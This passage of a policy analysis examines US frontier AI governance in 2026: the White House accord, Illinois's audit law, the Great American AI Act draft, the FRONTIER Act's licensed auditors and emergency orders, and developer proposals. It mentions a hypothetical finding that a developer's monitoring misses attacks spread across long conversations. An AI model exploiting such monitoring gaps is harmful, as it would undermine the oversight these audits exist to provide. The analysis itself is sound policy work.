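- **By December 31, 2026,** each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

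These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because a company either has an auditor on January 1 or doesn't, but much is still vague. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the controls are meant to monitor how models behave in "critical areas" that nobody has defined. The White House says only that companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or publishing the results.

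Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that recent hacking incidents were a reason to put less faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on internet policy, called for strong legal liability and regulation instead. By contrast, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at Jia's university, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

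The accord does weaken one part of the case against opt-in certification. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors without any safe harbor, so reputation and White House pressure can apparently secure participation from most of the leading American developers. But the accord is an inexact test of Ball's scheme, because a company that chooses its own auditor risks less than one that must satisfy a licensed certifier. Two companies also declined to join despite the president's personal involvement.

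There is no evidence yet on whether outside scrutiny under the accord can stop a dangerous release. A useful test would be an auditor objecting to a model shortly before launch, forcing the company to decide whether to delay. The public might never learn of the dispute, since the company has no deadline for publishing its auditor's findings. Even a delay would show only that the company chose to listen, because the accord gives the auditor no power to require one.

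## The move from voluntary certification to required audits and federal bills

Ball's 2025 framework combined licensed private certifiers with voluntary participation and protection from tort claims. Legislators and companies have since kept the certifiers but mostly dropped the other two parts. In Congress, they have also combined the certifiers with federal preemption, which supporters of private governance had hoped to avoid. Ball was among the first to separate the parts of his original design.

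### Ball's draft statute

In October 2025, after leaving the White House, Ball published a bill for Congress that had no certifiers in it. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would give developers three years of relief from some state laws in return for two kinds of disclosure:

- **A safety framework.** A company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months would publish its plan for catastrophic risks, including when it would stop training or releasing a model.
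- **A model specification.** A company with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would describe how it intends its models to behave and how it protects children, provided that minors might foreseeably use its products. Developers of language models made mainly for children would have the same duty at any size.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* uses two companies to explain the separate thresholds. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligent system. The public therefore needs its safety framework, but there is no product for a specification to describe. Character.AI has popular chatbots but probably spends too little on research for the bill to require a safety framework.

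For three years, states would be unable to impose new duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. States could still regulate deployers and apply their general laws, including tort law. The disclosure duties would remain after the three years, and the FTC would enforce them.

The draft applies Ball's more favorable view of the common law, describing tort law as better suited to AI than static regulation or licensing. It contains no safe harbor, so a certifier would have had no legal protection to offer developers. It mentions outside verifiers only in requiring each safety framework to explain when and how the developer uses them, and a developer could presumably comply by stating that it doesn't use any.

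Ball called the disclosures a modest burden in exchange for three years of preemption, and noted that most frontier developers already wrote safety frameworks. That also made the draft weak as a compromise, because states would have given up power over four subjects in return for the public receiving documents that largely existed. The bar on disclosure rules might also have displaced much of SB 53, which Newsom had just signed, although the word "new" leaves it unclear whether the bar applied to laws already in force.

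### Federal control without a statute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how quickly the Trump administration changed its position. Officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI began to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and some considered requiring a license before release, as the government does for new drugs. The president's order in early June was milder. It set up the voluntary review of models' hacking abilities mentioned earlier, with the National Security Agency in charge.

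On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, using its export-control powers to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone for nineteen days.

Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers that Congress had not designed for AI and that may not have been lawful, and that they gave Anthropic no due process. He does not say whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious the model's vulnerability was. He expects that without legislation, the executive branch and the security agencies will keep handling serious risks case by case.

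This changed the alternatives to a middle path. The earlier dispute was between state rules and a federal law that would cancel them. After June, if Congress did nothing, a few officials would likely be able to shut down a model without publishing a standard or holding a hearing, so developers and supporters of strict oversight both had reasons to want a statute.

### Illinois's audit requirement

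Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) combines disclosure duties like California's and New York's with a yearly audit by an independent third party. Large developers must undergo the audit, whereas assessment under California's SB 813 is voluntary.

The law sets few requirements for the quality of the audit. According to Bullock, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence". The first requirement has little content yet because there are no agreed standards for frontier AI audits. The law also gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details, and the developer pays the auditor.

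Bullock predicts a race to the bottom, because only the uncertain threat of lawsuits discourages developers from hiring auditors who will approve them without scrutiny. He thinks the provisions are well designed for a state law, and blames the limited capacity of any state government to run a technical program for companies based elsewhere. The criticism is fair, though a state could reduce the problem by licensing its auditors. Illinois now requires audits but doesn't license the auditors. California will have approved IVOs, but using them will be voluntary for developers.

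### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, eight days before the Fable 5 order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined compulsory audits with licensed auditors. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Trahan had wanted more oversight. Bullock describes the draft as a compromise in which each accepted what the other wanted.

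Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the main terms were:

- **Coverage.** The audit duty applied to a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- **Audits.** A licensed IVO would examine the developer twice a year. It would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether its safeguards were good enough.
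- **Licensing.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models, would license the IVOs and could revoke their licenses. Bullock reports that the draft authorized $100 million a year for it.
- **Penalties.** A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. One that refused to hire an IVO for a year could therefore owe $365 million.
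- **Expiry.** The disclosure and audit duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft also set a standard for acceptable risk, under which a developer's safeguards were adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Elected officials would therefore have chosen the outcome, as Hadfield and Clark recommend, but the standard would have left IVOs a great deal to decide.

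Suppose Tamarack's next model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average harm is $10 billion, so an IVO that compared only averages would find the safeguards adequate. If the benefits were $5 billion, the model would fail with the same safeguards. The test lets a more useful model be more dangerous, regardless of whether the people who benefit also bear the risk. An IVO could reasonably give more weight to disasters, but the draft did not require this.

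#### Which state laws it would displace

The draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. It exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model's release.

Some commentators thought this covered only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that courts would read it so narrowly, because they have often considered what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the ban effectively did so.

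A court that reasoned the same way could strike down a state chatbot rule if developers could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new AI law and parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Several states' child safety rules for chatbots were also at risk.

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judges it "net-negative" as written because of this clause. He worries most that the clause would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable. His judgment depends on the predictions that states would respond well to new risks and that Congress would leave an outdated federal law in place. Both are plausible, given that states have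 passed AI laws much more easily than Congress so far.

Bullock also found that developers could pay penalties for failing to hire an IVO or give it access, but the draft did not clearly require them to fix the problems it found. Fathom read the draft as giving attorneys general a way to stop dangerous deployments in court. The text supports Bullock's reading, because the court orders it allowed would enforce the duties in the audit section, and those duties did not clearly include fixing a weak safeguard.

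The full draft never became a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers did not expect the draft to leave committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

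The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides the developers of models above the same computing threshold by size:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |
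| Who does the checking | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | The auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the assessment |

ARI makes the same distinction between compliance and adequacy, but would never delegate the judgment of adequacy. The bill, however, gives that judgment to private IVOs. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the IVOs and approves their methods. The test is still whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk.

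Fewer developers would need an IVO than under the June draft. That draft would have covered a company with steady revenue of $1 billion a year, but its $3 billion over three years falls short of the new threshold. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model, officials would need a new law to cover it, which is the problem with fixed thresholds that Ball described.

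The bill improves on the June draft for certifiers in two ways. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one that can take on a client, so developers would not have to buy a service that nobody offers. An IVO also keeps its license when a client's model proves unsafe, provided the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The draft would have required Commerce to revoke the license even then, punishing IVOs for their clients' decisions.

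#### What happens after a bad assessment

Suppose Tamarack is a very large developer, and Keel, now a federal IVO, finds that Tamarack's monitoring misses attacks spread over long conversations. Keel sends its report to Tamarack and the Under Secretary at the same time. Tamarack has 14 days to describe what it will do, and Keel then has seven days to say whether that response is enough. Tamarack must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

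Tamarack could answer that it plans to do nothing. The bill penalizes withholding records or failing to respond, but has no specific penalty for leaving the weakness unfixed. Commerce might be able to require a fix through its rules, and an attorney general could sue if Tamarack had broken its own published framework. Otherwise, the pressure to fix it would come from publicity and the risk that a jury would later read Keel's report.

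Ball's voluntary scheme is stricter in this one respect, since Tamarack would get no safe harbor until it satisfied Keel. Developers can't opt out of assessment by a federal IVO, but failing it may have milder consequences than failing to win a certificate under Ball's scheme. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for this to change, so that government could push companies to close gaps early instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

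The bill's legal protection goes to the IVOs. People harmed by a catastrophe cannot sue an IVO that assessed the model responsible unless there is clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the owners would have no claim against Keel even if Keel had deliberately ignored the danger. The hospital that lost $4 million in the earlier example could try to sue Keel, because its loss is too small to count as a catastrophe. The immunity presumably exists because few organizations would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also gives IVOs less reason to guard against the worst harms, leaving the threat of losing their license as the main incentive.

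#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that Leicht found missing from private governance. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. An IVO that found one would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

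These orders have limits that the June shutdown lacked. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can get a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new written finding to renew it. No other official, including the president, could stop a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Some of the discretion would remain. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a nineteen-day shutdown could still end before a judge reviewed it. An administration could also return to export controls by citing a danger that was not both catastrophic and imminent. The procedure would still be a large improvement on what happened in June, because the Secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and state what would end the order.

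#### A narrower bar on state law, with no end date

The preemption clause closely follows the wording of Ball's 2025 draft. Both would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in listed subject areas. Ball's list had four areas and expired after three years. The bill lists three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk, and has no expiry date:

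- disclosure about risks and safeguards
- outside audits and verification
- reporting of incidents

This is much closer to Bullock's subject-by-subject approach, and in his July essay he called such a one-for-one exchange a very reasonable compromise. States would keep their tort law, child safety rules and power over deployers, and their whistleblower protections appear safe too. But the permanent bar worsens another of his concerns, because a framework written for the models of 2026 could block stronger state laws indefinitely.

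The clause may also disappoint the industry. A state requirement to have a way to shut a model down, like the one in SB 1047, is not obviously about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so it could survive. States could then impose safeguards that differ from state to state, though no state could audit them.

Timing is a more immediate problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's federal proposal and warns that preemption can take effect long before the institutions meant to replace state law are in place. The FRONTIER Act has this flaw, as shown in the following schedule, which assumes that Commerce licenses the first available IVO one year after the bill becomes law.

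| Time after enactment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | States can no longer enforce the laws that the clause covers; developers must publish a report with each new model |
| 6 months | Commerce's rules on safety frameworks and IVO licenses are due, along with a federal channel for incident reports |
| 1 year | Large developers must have published a framework and hired an auditor |
| 2 years | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
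| 2.5 years | The first IVO reports are due at the latest |

If courts read the clause to cover laws already in force, then for most of the first year no government could require a developer to publish a safety framework. The word "new" might exempt SB 53 and the Illinois audits, but "enforce" suggests that the clause covers existing laws too, and the question would stay open until a court ruled. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

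### Where developers and advocates stand

Two days before the June draft, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which asks Congress to require yearly outside audits and periodic technical assessments by organizations that CAISI certifies. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks.

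The plan rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although a safe harbor was the central reward in Ball's framework. So, at least in public, one of the companies that stood to gain most from that framework was not asking for it. Ball had also changed his position. By mid-2026 he was calling for independent auditors, and in July he joined OpenAI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks the exchange could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details are good. Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, is more skeptical. She points out that a test that cannot stop a release is more like advice, and that the rule on missed deadlines weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest. She also asks why government should build a private auditing industry for about five developers when it could examine them itself. This objection is strong because licensing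 auditors saves government little work when there are so few developers.

OpenAI also has a plan in case Congress does nothing. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, urges states to pass matching laws that would together amount to a national standard, and names independent audits as one of three essential parts. He also called the House draft a productive step. Matching laws would reduce the patchwork without preemption, but only as long as no large state added requirements of its own.

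Google's proposal stays closest to voluntary oversight. Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, describes a "middle way" in which an industry-backed body under federal supervision sets safety standards and verifies voluntary audits. The body could draw on the industry's expertise, but companies would influence the standards and could choose to ignore them. Walker's short summary does not mention state law.

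Fathom would keep verification voluntary except for catastrophic risks. It criticizes OpenAI's plan because developers would hire their own auditors, and because CAISI would set the audit method without deciding what counts as safe enough. Fathom also concedes that competition among IVOs, one of Ball's main arguments for private certifiers, fits a voluntary system better than a compulsory one.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act on grounds similar to Ball's. The bill licenses organizations to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so the tests can change as the models change.

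### Whether verification is still an alternative to preemption

| Proposal or law | Is participation compulsory? | Who sets the standard? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework, 2025 | No | Mostly the certifiers | Certified developers avoid tort claims over customer misuse |
| Ball's draft statute, October 2025 | Disclosure is; there are no certifiers | The developer | No new duties on developers in four areas for three years |
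| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for yearly audits | Mostly the developer's framework, within the law's requirements | Remains, but can accept compliance with matching federal rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Yes, above $500 million in yearly revenue | Congress sets a general test; CAISI approves the IVOs' methods | No laws specifically regulating model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, with IVOs only for the largest developers | Congress sets a general test; Commerce approves the IVOs' methods | No new duties on developers in three areas, with no end date |
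| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes | CAISI sets audit and assessment methods | Preempted on the same frontier risks |
| Google, June 2026 | No | An industry-backed body under federal oversight | Not specified in the summary |
| Fathom, June 2026 | Yes for catastrophic risks; no for other harms | Government sets outcomes; IVOs choose methods | Not specified |
| Bullock, July 2026 | Yes | Federal rules, with licensed auditors | Preempted only where a federal rule covers the same issue |

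In Congress, supporters of preemption now include private verification in what they offer supporters of regulation. The 2025 moratorium contained no such concessions. Ball's draft added disclosure, and the June draft added compulsory audits by licensed bodies. The July bill added a power to suspend dangerous models, while the bar on state law became narrower but permanent. Supporters of preemption have had to offer more each time, and they still don't have a deal.

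The exchange may not survive the change of control in the House. If the bill became the federal minimum that Trahan now wants, developers would have both a federal IVO and state audits, and Republicans who accepted the IVOs to get preemption would have less reason to vote for them. Outside audits are also losing some of their value as a concession, because Illinois already requires them and the companies in the September accord have promised to hire auditors without preemption in return.

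Fathom argued in 2025 that certification made it unnecessary to choose between preemption and a patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed, depends on preemption to prevent such a patchwork on catastrophic risk. Fathom did not mention the preemption clause in its statement welcoming the bill, though an organization can reasonably accept a clause it dislikes to get a system it has promoted for years.

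State certification could continue alongside the federal system. Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813 impose no obligations on developers that don't participate, so a bar on "new substantive obligations" would probably not affect them. It could well displace Illinois's compulsory audit. A very large developer with a federal IVO would have little reason to buy a state assessment of the same catastrophic risks, but it might still want one for privacy or ordinary injuries, which Connecticut's pilot covers and the federal bill does not.
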